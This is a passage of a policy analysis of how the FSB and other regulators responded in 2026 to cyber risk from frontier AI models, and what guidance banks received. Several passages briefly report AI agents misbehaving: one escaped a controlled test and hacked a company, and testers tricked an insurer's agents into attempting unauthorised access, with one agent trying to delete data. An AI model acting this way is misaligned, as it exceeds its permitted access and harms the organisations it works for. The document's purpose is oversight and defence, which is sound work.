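Officials changed how they ranked risks during the year. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Press Briefing* (2026), held on 14 April, focused on public and private debt, investors who trade with borrowed money, and private credit. Tobias Adrian, who heads the department responsible, mentioned AI and cyberattacks only at the end.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Προειδοποίηση ESRB για την AI* (2026), an article in Greek. Another Greek article, newmoney's *ESRB*, reported that on 26 November the board placed cyber risk first among the main threats, ahead of a fall in the value of American AI companies and strained public finances. In August, the FSB's chair had called cyber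 risk the most immediate concern.

The "most immediate" risk is not necessarily the largest. A cyberattack could disrupt payments within hours, whereas losses on private credit would probably build over months. That is a good reason to prepare for cyber risk first, but it does not show that cyberattacks will cost the financial system more than bad loans will. Any single estimate of the expected loss would be mostly guesswork because there are so few AI-driven attacks on banks to study.

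The FSB could compare the risks by asking how soon the damage could arrive, how bad a realistic severe case would be, and how much preparation would reduce the damage. Damage from cyber risk could come soon, and preparation would reduce it a lot. Its severity is much less certain and depends on what else is going wrong. The European board warned that several of its main risks could materialise together, and a payment outage during a bond market panic would do far more harm than the same outage in a calm week.

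### Signs of a poor assessment

The easiest mistake is to count flaws without asking which ones attackers can exploit. Given a total of 37,966 possible flaws, a bank needs to know how many are real, how many are in software it runs, whether an attacker can reach them and whether a patch exists. Without those answers, the total is not enough to support a warning about financial stability.

Another mistake is to mix results from different versions of a model. Epoch AI found that confusion between the two versions of Mythos Preview had muddled the public debate about whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Old results can also understate the risk. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple between April and December.

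Supervisors should also sort reports of attacks, separating attempted sign-ins from break-ins, stolen customer data from halted payments, and confirmed AI use from suspected use. The Korean thefts were serious for 67,000 people, but anyone assessing them as a near miss for the financial system should explain how payments would have failed.

A reassuring assessment deserves the same scrutiny. If it concludes that banks are prepared, it should state the scenario, how long the disruption lasts and who tested the recovery. It should also list evidence that would change its conclusion, such as a confirmed AI-run break-in at a clearing house, or a month in which attackers regularly exploited flaws in banking software within three days of a patch.

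## Sharing the assessment with members, other countries and the public

The FSB appears to have published no separate assessment of Mythos in 2026. Its *Cyber Resilience* page for that year lists mostly letters, meeting notices and the sound practices for banks' own use of AI. To learn how the FSB judged the risk, readers have to compare the letters from its chair, Bailey, to the G20 with the FSB's statements after Plenary meetings. These texts discuss AI-driven cyberattacks briefly, so small changes in wording matter.

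### April and June

Bailey (2026) wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors ahead of their meeting on 16 April. The FSB's summary of the letter covers the war in the Middle East and the need to monitor government bond markets, asset prices and private credit more closely. It does not mention Mythos or AI. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* later described the focus on AI in his August letter as a departure from the previous two letters.

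The omission is weak evidence of how worried officials were. Bailey spoke about Mythos in dramatic terms in New York two days before the G20 meeting, and FSB representatives discussed it the next day. The letter was probably close to final by then. The FSB's copy of Bailey's July 2025 letter has the reference PLEN/2025/36-REV, which suggests that Plenary members receive drafts as numbered papers and can ask for changes. If the April letter went through the same process, Bailey had little time to add a passage on Mythos, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Still, a minister who read only the summary would not have learned that the FSB was looking at Mythos.

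The Plenary met in London on 1 June. In its statement, the FSB (2026) named the war in the Middle East and "the unveiling of powerful frontier AI models" as two new developments that had complicated the risks. It said that such models "may sharply increase cyber risks", and that patching was important but could add to problems if "rushed or poorly executed". The FSB did not name Mythos or Anthropic in the statement. It separately warned that outages at "critical nodes in the financial system" could cause disruption, but did not link them to AI.

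The remark about patching is correct but of little use to a bank, because the FSB gave no view on how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw. As the invented example of the 400 servers showed, whether faster patching is worth the extra failures depends on that speed. A bank that wanted to keep its monthly patching schedule could have quoted the remark to justify doing so.

### The letter of 28 August

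Bailey (2026) wrote much more about the subject in his next letter, dated 28 August. The FSB published it on 31 August, as G20 ministers began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The letter was only two pages long, according to Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists the other topics it covered, which were government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money to buy shares.

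Bailey wrote that frontier AI might be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). OSFI had already warned about speed and scale in April. The economics change because attacks become cheaper, so a small bank that was never worth a skilled attacker's time may become worth attacking.

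He thought this could damage confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few outside suppliers. An incident could also cross borders through shared suppliers, shared infrastructure and international business, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). Differences between countries in law, cyber capability and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability", Bailey wrote. If he is right, members have a selfish reason to inform countries outside the FSB, because weak defences there can hurt banks at home.

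Bailey asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", Martin reported. A bank's recovery plan would not meet that standard if it relied on the bank's cloud supplier still working. Bailey also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". This means starting with empty machines, reinstalling the operating system and programs, and loading data from a backup that the attacker could not reach. A bank may have to do this after a serious break-in because it can no longer trust anything the attacker could have changed.

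In June the FSB Plenary had mainly cautioned against patching software in haste. By August Bailey, the FSB's chair, was treating a faster pace as unavoidable and asking firms to prepare to handle it safely. He told firms and authorities to expect "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". He also saw a use for frontier AI in defence, provided that firms' procedures for testing, changing and restoring systems kept up.

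Bailey told governments that many jurisdictions had no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying the most advanced models. He wrote that supporting safe release around the world "should in my view be a priority". He presented this as his own view, and the Plenary, which works by consensus, had said nothing similar in June. Finance ministries and central banks mostly do not control the release of AI models, so he was in effect asking ministers to press the rest of their governments.

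The FSB was less specific about its own plans. It was exploring how financial firms could safely use frontier models for cyber defence, and how to improve response to and recovery from severe operational disruptions. In its press release, the FSB (2026) said only that it was "looking at what steps it can take, within its mandate and expertise", and it gave no timetable for this work.

### How strong was the August verdict?

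On its website, the FSB (2026) summed up the letter by calling AI's potential impact on cyber risk "the most immediate concern to the financial system". Bailey's phrase comes from the letter's passage on frontier AI, so he may have meant only that cyberattacks were the most pressing of that technology's effects on finance, although on its own the phrase sounds like a ranking of all the risks the FSB monitors. If it is such a ranking, it puts cyber risk above private credit and the energy shock, with which Macklem said officials had to compare it. It also puts an attack that had not happened ahead of strain in government bond markets that had already led a government to intervene. The Straits Times reported that the US Treasury had acted earlier in August to hold down long-term bond yields.

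It is also unclear what had changed since June. Bailey referred to "recent developments" that showed why resilience had to keep up with AI's abilities. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Martin linked the letter to several such incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents and reports from FSB members could each plausibly explain the stronger language, but nothing published shows that the reports changed Bailey's mind.

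Ministers did not publicly take up his request. Their statement of 1 September, in the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), does not mention protocols for releasing models. It recognises the importance of addressing AI's risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks", and supports using AI to strengthen cyber resilience. Its longest passage on AI is about growth, and predicts that economies that embrace the technology responsibly will probably lead. The ministers supported the FSB's work in general.

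### October and November

On 12 October, ahead of a meeting in Bangkok, the FSB published *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). It said the letter set out work on AI and stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The FSB released the final sound practices and a note on stablecoins with the letter. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) listed volatile government bonds, private credit and AI among the risks the FSB highlighted.

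The Plenary met again on 16 and 17 November in Basel. In their statement, members said that the arrival of advanced AI models had raised risks in the financial system, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report. In June they had said only that such models "may" increase cyber risks. But cyberattacks were less prominent than in August, and the statement gave more attention to the debt that companies were taking on to invest in AI and to the defaults that could follow if revenues disappointed. A year earlier, before Mythos, the Plenary's concern about AI had been the high price of AI-related securities.

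Members discussed doing more work on operational resilience and on AI and fraud, and whether to update earlier FSB publications. According to a note to the statement, jurisdictions use different terms for AI, including "super intelligence". Members evidently still lacked a shared vocabulary after seven months of discussion, which makes it harder to combine their answers to questions about such models.

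AI is one of the FSB's priorities for 2027, along with stablecoins, finance outside the banking system and cross-border payments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that the full work programme is due early in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how much of the AI work will cover attackers and how much will cover banks' own use of AI.

### What members and the public received

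Members had the most opportunities to learn about the risks. They had the discussion on 15 April, two Plenary meetings, and the Anthropic briefing, if it took place. They also receive papers that nobody else sees. If the "36" on Bailey's July 2025 letter is a running number, Plenary members had received about three dozen papers on all subjects by the middle of that year. One or more of the 2026 papers may well have dealt with Mythos, but no published document confirms it.

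The public received the FSB's conclusions without the evidence behind them. The first FSB text to mention the cyber risk from frontier models came out eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the first detailed one after nearly five months. Both were free for anyone to read, including banks' security staff, software suppliers and officials in countries with no seat at the FSB. National authorities could also pass them on, as the Bank of Japan did when it posted the November statement on its website the next day. But the June statement gives no figures for how exposed banks are, and press and law-firm accounts of the August letter report none.

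Companies had one more channel, a roundtable on how the public and private sectors can prepare for and manage major operational disruptions together. The FSB announced it on its *Cyber Resilience* page in late summer or early autumn, in an entry that does not mention AI. The roundtable was a sensible use of the FSB's ability to bring people together, because the firms that would have to restore a failed payment system are not FSB members.

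### Countries outside the FSB

About 70 jurisdictions depend on the Regional Consultative Groups for direct contact with the FSB. The IMF officials who worried in May about poorer countries' weaker defences also pointed to those countries' limited resources, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Countries outside the FSB also had less chance to learn about the risk directly, because they were not represented at the April discussion and few if any of their banks and agencies could try the model in its first months.

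The FSB filed several of the groups' 2026 meetings under cyber risk. The table lists those held after Anthropic announced Mythos, plus the July meeting in Mauritius, which the FSB did not file under that subject. The autumn meeting dates are estimates based on the order of the FSB's entries.

| Group | Meeting | Published sign that AI or cyber risk came up |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | Grand Cayman, May | Filed under cyber resilience |
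| Europe | Vienna, 2–3 June | Agenda item on advanced AI models |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Mauritius, 16–17 July | None |
| Americas | Mexico City, by 12 October | Filed under cyber resilience |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Maseru, mid-October to mid-November | Filed under cyber resilience |
| Europe | Bern, mid-October to mid-November | Filed under cyber resilience |
| Asia | Sydney, after the November Plenary | Filed under cyber resilience |

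The clearest example is the Vienna meeting, which began the day after the London Plenary. The FSB (2026) listed "financial stability implications of advanced AI models" among the meeting's topics, so non-member authorities in Europe could hear about the Plenary's discussion almost at once.

Authorities in sub-Saharan Africa may have waited much longer. The FSB (2026) listed financial vulnerabilities, cross-border payments, stablecoins and extreme weather as topics for the July meeting in Mauritius. The host's account, the Bank of Mauritius' *Financial Stability Board Regional Consultative Group for Sub-Saharan Africa Convenes in Mauritius* (2026), does not mention AI or cyber risk either. Somebody may still have raised Mythos, since the meeting discussed "other emerging risks" and one of its chairs, Lesetja Kganyago, governs the central bank of South Africa, an FSB member. But the FSB did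 not file any of this group's meetings under cyber resilience until the one in Maseru, at least six months after Anthropic's announcement.

This matters because the group reaches much of the continent. In 2024 the FSB listed authorities from 11 countries as members, including Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, as well as the two central banks that serve West and Central African states.

Even the autumn entries are weak evidence, because a session on cyber risk can be routine. The European group had "cyber risks for financial institutions" on its agenda in November 2025 (FSB, 2025), five months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. The two remaining groups, which cover the Commonwealth of Independent States and the Middle East and North Africa, have no 2026 meetings listed on the FSB's page since Mythos appeared. They may have met and discussed the model without the FSB filing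 the meeting under this subject.

In August the FSB appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi Central Bank, as its Regional Engagement Chair, to advise on how the groups can contribute more to its work. Their contributions would help if, for example, a supervisor in Zambia noticed attacks that richer countries had not yet seen. But in 2026 getting information to non-members was more urgent. The FSB gives special weight to emerging and developing economies at one Plenary each year, in this case November's. The Japanese report says several sessions took up their concerns but mentions none about AI.

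The FSB Secretariat could have informed these countries before their next meeting by emailing all six groups a short note in June. The note could have covered what the Plenary had concluded, which parts rested on independent tests, and where to find technical advice. Members would have found little in it to object to.

### Public warning or confidential circulation

The arguments for publishing OSFI's warning apply even more strongly to the FSB, because many of the countries that need its warnings are not members. Public pressure is also one of the few tools the FSB has. It cannot order a government to adopt rules for releasing AI models, but it can embarrass governments that have none, even if the ministers in Asheville did not respond.

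When it publishes an assessment, the FSB has to leave out the details a bank could use most, such as which suppliers many banks share. Officials may also soften the text so that every member can accept it, and they have to consider its effect on market confidence. Bailey warned in his letter that cyber risk could undermine that confidence, and a careless warning about a particular payment system could do the same.

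When an assessment is shared confidentially, officials can be specific and admit what they do not know. But mistakes are harder to catch, because fewer people read the text and those who do may hesitate to contradict a colleague in front of others.

The FSB could have published in the spring most of what it needed to say about Mythos. By June, OSFI had warned about near-simultaneous attacks and AISI had published test results. The FSB could have summarized these in two pages, with a sentence on how reliable each finding was, and revealed nothing that attackers did not already know. It could have shared the more sensitive facts only with members. The FSB may have divided its material this way, but the public part came late and contained little evidence.

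### What would show that members shared facts

Published conclusions do not prove that members shared the underlying facts. A well-informed official could have written the June sentences on AI from public sources, since OSFI's April bulletin had already covered both the threat and the danger of rushed updates. Others had also publicly made much of the August letter's case before it appeared. The IMF had written about shared suppliers in May, and Martin noted that Bailey's point about patching echoed a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

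The best hint that the FSB pooled information from several countries is Bailey's statement that many jurisdictions lack protocols for releasing advanced models. Making that claim with confidence requires comparing countries, and the FSB is well placed to ask them about their protocols. But the reports of the letter give no number of jurisdictions, and Bailey may have been relying on general knowledge.

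Better evidence would start with the date of the request for information that Macklem described in April, the questions it contained and the number of members that replied. A dated summary with a list of recipients would show that the FSB passed the results on, as would figures that only members could supply, such as the number of jurisdictions where no bank or public agency had tested Mythos by June. It would be even more convincing if a recipient, ideally a central bank outside the FSB, said what it had received and what it did differently as a result.

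Some of this could become public without the FSB's help. An access-to-information request like the one for OSFI's email might produce a questionnaire or a covering note, though officials would probably black out much of it. The FSB could also publish the basic numbers without naming any country or bank. It released its annual report for 2025 in March 2026, and the next one would be a natural place for them.

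## Turning shared information into guidance for banks

A bank warned that attackers can exploit a flaw within hours also needs to know which of its routines are no longer safe, what to do instead, who is responsible and how its supervisor will check. In 2026 the FSB came closest to giving such advice in its 12 sound practices for adopting AI. But it wrote most of them for banks that use AI, and attackers with a model like Mythos can also hit banks that don't.

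### Where the practices came from

Macklem's assessment committee gathered the information on Mythos, but the practices came from Michelle Bowman's supervisory cooperation committee. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led that committee's work on AI. In the FSB's press release for the draft, Bowman called the final report "a US G20 deliverable", which suggests that the United States, as holder of the G20 presidency, had asked for it. She also said members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe".

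The FSB published its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June, nine days after the London Plenary. It took comments until 22 July and released the final report on 15 October. The draft offers a "menu" of practices from which banks, insurers and other firms can choose. The FSB suggested more robust practices for large, closely connected institutions than for small ones.

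The FSB said in its June press release that it had not designed the practices for the recent risks from frontier AI, although some of them would help. The law firm Orrick (2026) repeated this caveat to its readers. A banker who opened only the draft could easily have missed it, because the executive summary and introduction list other limits but not this one.

The draft describes the threat without naming Mythos. The FSB wrote that some models can find and exploit flaws by themselves, which "significantly" compresses the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. OSFI had used nearly the same words in April. The FSB also cited a 2026 OSFI publication, probably the April bulletin, as an example of national guidance on AI and cyber risk. If so, a national warning about Mythos reached an FSB text, though the FSB could have found it on OSFI's website rather than through Macklem's exercise.

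In the final version, the FSB warned that some advanced models "may also materially increase the speed and scale of cyber attacks", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It also listed a weaker ability to detect cyber threats as a risk of not adopting AI. Neither PYMNTS nor DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) mentions the June caveat, so their accounts don't show whether the FSB kept it. But the 12 subjects are the same as in June, and none is frontier AI.

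### AI used by banks and AI used against them

A bank's own AI can approve the wrong loan, leak customer data or delete files. The bank can limit these risks by testing the AI, restricting what it may do or deciding not to use it. The bank has no such control over an attacker's AI, so it can only make its own systems harder to break into and quicker to restore.

The two problems overlap when an attacker manipulates the bank's own AI. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers could trick the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

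The FSB divides the practices into four on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI from planning to retirement. It does not sort them by whose AI causes the problem, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the draft.

| Practice | What the bank does | Help against attackers' AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | | |
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fits its use of AI to its strategy and appetite for risk | Indirect, through the board's control of budgets |
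| 2. Governance and accountability | Decides who is responsible for AI | Little |
| 3. AI risk management | Adds AI to its risk procedures and records where it uses AI | Little, because the record leaves out other software |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Updates skills and controls as AI changes | Some, because staff watch for new AI capabilities |
| **Managing AI** | | |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judges the importance and risk of each use of AI | Little |
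| 6. Technology selection | Chooses AI that suits the task and its risks | Little |
| 7. Data governance | Keeps the data for its AI accurate and secure | Little |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Understands how its AI reaches results, or adds other controls | Little |
| 9. Performance management | Tests and monitors its AI | Little |
| 10. Human oversight | Supervises AI according to its risk and autonomy | Some, if an attacker manipulates the bank's AI |
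| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Protects its systems, runs tests and shares information | Direct |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manages its dependence on outside AI providers | Partial, because most software suppliers do not provide AI |

A bank could follow most of this list well and be no safer from Mythos. The list is guidance on adopting AI, so this isn't a fault, but a supervisor who asks about cyberattacks would be mistaken to accept "we follow the FSB's practices" as an answer.

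### The practices that matter most for Mythos

Practice 11, on cybersecurity, contains most of the useful advice. In the draft, the FSB told banks to list which systems connect to the internet and whether they need to, and to isolate the most valuable ones. Banks should use several layers of defence, because an advanced model may get past one of them. They should install patches "promptly but securely" and work out whether they can keep pace with faster attackers. If no patch exists, they can use "virtual patching", which intercepts attempts to exploit a flaw without fixing it.

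The FSB also encouraged banks to use advanced models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and to include AI in their crisis exercises. It pointed to a library of scenarios from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, the British body that had declared the industry "prepared" in April. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI to get past a bank's controls and create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorised payments. This is a good test of fraud controls, but a bank worried about Mythos would also need to rehearse its response to a flaw that affects many banks at once.

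Practice 12 covers suppliers of AI rather than the shared suppliers that worried OSFI and the IMF. The draft tells banks to check AI providers before signing, secure rights to information and audits, and plan how to operate without them. If a provider won't disclose enough, the bank can test more, limit what it uses the AI for, or not use the provider at all. Makers of ordinary payments software or operating systems are covered mainly when they add AI to their products. For other suppliers, banks have to rely on older guidance on third parties, including the FSB's from 2023, which the draft cites.

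The draft describes forms of human oversight ranging from a person approving every decision to looser arrangements in which people set the limits and can stop the system. One large bank in its case studies uses an agent to spot new kinds of fraud and propose rules for blocking them, but the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent helped reduce the bank's fraud losses by more than 20% in a year.

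People cannot practically approve every action as the number of agents grows, so the FSB expects banks to use AI to monitor other AI, with people responding to alerts. Some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Monitoring matters for patching because a bank that must install far more patches will be tempted to let an agent do it. The agent would need wide access to critical systems, so it would be dangerous if it misread an instruction or an attacker took it over.

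The governance practices are less technical, but they determine who acts on a warning. Under practice 4, a bank watches for new AI capabilities, talks to other banks and authorities, and reviews its controls after near misses. A bank that already worked this way in April should have had someone whose job included reading Anthropic's announcement and asking what it meant for the patching schedule. The board would then have had to fund any change.

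### What changed between June and October

The main changes concerned agents. In the final version, the FSB said closer human oversight would be critical for higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report. The FSB attributed the changes to comments on the draft, banks' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls involved. The FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and third parties, according to DIGIT.

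The advice on triggers built on the draft, which had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for payments above a certain value, as The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June. The draft had included these in a long list of steps a bank might take, and the final version made them more prominent. The Standard also cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector were already using agents, more than half of them only in pilots. Many firms could therefore still set triggers before agents spread through their operations.

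The FSB also dropped a suggestion that banks adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some merit, since a new employee has a manager, limited access and a record of what they do. But the FSB now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might delete them, for example, while an employee would know not to. PYMNTS reports that the FSB also warned that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank should therefore retest an agent after such a change rather than rely on the original approval.

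The FSB received comments from banking associations, AI companies, campaigners and private individuals. Several wanted advice that someone could check. An individual who signed as Stephen T proposed five additions to turn aspirations into controls that a supervisor could examine. One was for banks to test that they can switch off their agents, because the draft said that people may find it difficult or impossible to override an agent's actions. Devin, another individual, wanted banks to keep evidence for each important decision that relied on AI, so that a supervisor could test a bank's practices without prescribing a particular technology. *Response to Consultation*, from EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, pointed to a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do.

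Better Markets, an American advocacy group, asked the FSB to acknowledge wider dangers, including investors' growing exposure to a few AI companies. None of the FSB's seven consultation questions was specifically about attackers' use of AI, which may be one reason the changes reported in October mostly concern banks' own systems.

### A worked example: one flaw, 31 banks

In a hypothetical case, a bank processes card payments with an outside supplier's program that thirty other banks also use. On a Monday, the supplier announces a flaw that lets an attacker take over the payments server and says a patch will be ready on Thursday.

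If the bank had followed the draft, it would already know which of its servers run the program and which of them can be reached from the internet. It would have separated those servers from the rest of its network and limited who could log in to them. It would also have rehearsed losing its payments service, ideally with the supplier and other banks. If it had also followed the older guidance on third parties, its contract would require the supplier to report serious problems quickly.

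On Monday the bank would restrict access to the server, use virtual patching to block likely attacks, and search its records for signs that someone had already broken in. It would also share what it found through one of the industry's information-sharing centres. On Thursday it would test and install the patch. If an AI agent installed it, a person would approve the step before the agent touched the live server, and staff would be able to stop the agent. Afterwards, even if no attacker had got in, the bank would study what had gone wrong and change its controls where necessary.

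The draft leaves several of the hardest decisions open. For example, "promptly" could mean Thursday evening or two weeks later. The FSB could have asked each bank to set its own patching deadline for each critical system and record how often it missed those deadlines. A single deadline for every system would be a mistake, given the risks of rushed patching.

The practices also give the supplier no duties. If 31 banks call for help on Monday, the supplier decides whom to help first, and it may choose its biggest customer over the bank whose failure would do the most damage. The practices also don't settle whether a bank should take its payments service offline until Thursday. A national body such as Canada's Resiliency Group would have to coordinate that decision, because 31 banks shutting down their payments services at once could do as much harm as an attack.

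If an attacker got in, the bank would need to restore its systems. The draft tells banks to test their recovery, but its chapter on cyber risk does not mention rebuilding from empty machines, which Bailey recommended in August. The FSB noted that fewer AI tools existed for recovery than for other parts of cyber defence, so the bank would probably have less help from AI in restoring its systems than the attacker had in breaking in.

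### Getting non-binding guidance followed

No bank has to follow the practices, and the FSB says they are not an international standard. But national supervisors can write them into their own rules or ask banks about them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, predicted that they would probably influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own arrangements with the practices.

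A national supervisor can divide the subject, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done. In June it added a section on frontier AI to its web page on operational resilience, Mondaq (2026) reported. On 19 October it published a separate page with examples of good practice and areas for improvement in financial firms' own use of AI, according to Proskauer's *FinReg Monthly Update* (2026). Neither report links the pages to the FSB's practices. The division makes sense because a bank's head of payments can find advice on keeping services running during an attack without reading through advice on the bank's own use of AI.

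The FSB's record gives reason to doubt that members will act quickly. A 2025 report identified delayed or stalled implementation of FSB recommendations as a worrying trend. A group led by Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB and former vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve, then examined whether the way the FSB makes policy was part of the problem. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised the group's findings in October.

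Quarles's group found that the main causes were differences between countries in law, market structure and capacity to carry out policy. In some cases the FSB had added to the problem by taking too little account of these differences, which made its recommendations needlessly difficult or contentious to apply. Third-party risk shows how such differences can matter. Authorities in some countries directly oversee technology companies that are critical to banks. Authorities without that power have to work through the banks, even if they agree with everything the FSB writes about suppliers.

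For new risks, the group said the FSB should normally start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements as it learns more. The "synthetic employees" suggestion, which the FSB abandoned in October, supports this. If supervisors had turned it into rules in June, banks might have spent the summer redesigning personnel systems to comply. As attackers get faster, a fixed patching deadline could go out of date just as quickly.

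But a bank can easily claim to follow a principle, and the claim is hard to disprove. A bank that patches in two days and one that patches in 30 can both say they do it "promptly". Waiting to fully understand a risk before adding detail is also riskier with cyberattacks than with, say, a slow build-up of debt, because the first clear evidence may be an outage. The best compromise is to keep the principle broad but require banks to measure something. A supervisor can ask every bank for its slowest patching time now and use the answers to set a limit later.

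### What a supervisor could check

A revised policy document is weak evidence that a warning worked. A supervisor will learn more from what staff did differently, and when. It could ask a bank these questions:

- **How long did the last ten urgent patches take to reach the slowest critical system?** The supervisor should compare them with the ten before April 2026, and count failed patches too, in case the bank gained speed by skipping tests.
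- **What did the bank change in the three months after it received the warning?** A new patching schedule, an approved budget or a server taken off the internet all leave dated records. Minutes showing that a committee "noted" the warning do not count.
- **Who answers at the supplier on a Sunday night?** The bank should have called the number at least once, and should know which other critical services depend on the same company.
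- **Can staff stop an AI agent?** The supervisor can ask them to do it during the visit, on a test system, and see how long it takes and what else stops working.
- **How often do staff reject an agent's proposals?** The FSB's draft warns about people who approve everything. If staff have accepted 5,000 proposals in a row, either the agent is excellent or nobody is reading them.
- **What failed in the last exercise, and did it fail again in the next one?** At least one exercise should assume that a shared supplier is down and has no patch.

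Even good answers do not prove that the information caused the improvement. A bank might patch faster because its software supplier started releasing automatic updates, or because thieves had just robbed a competitor. Comparing the dates of these events helps to separate the explanations. In Canada, OSFI could also compare the banks that received its April email with credit unions that were not on the mailing list, although the two groups also differ in size and budget.

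The FSB can ask its members which of these questions their supervisors have put to banks and what they found. Since the practices are voluntary, its monitoring committee would have little basis for criticising a country that ignored them. It could still publish how many countries had checked their banks' patching times, which would show the others that this can be done and put some pressure on them to do the same.
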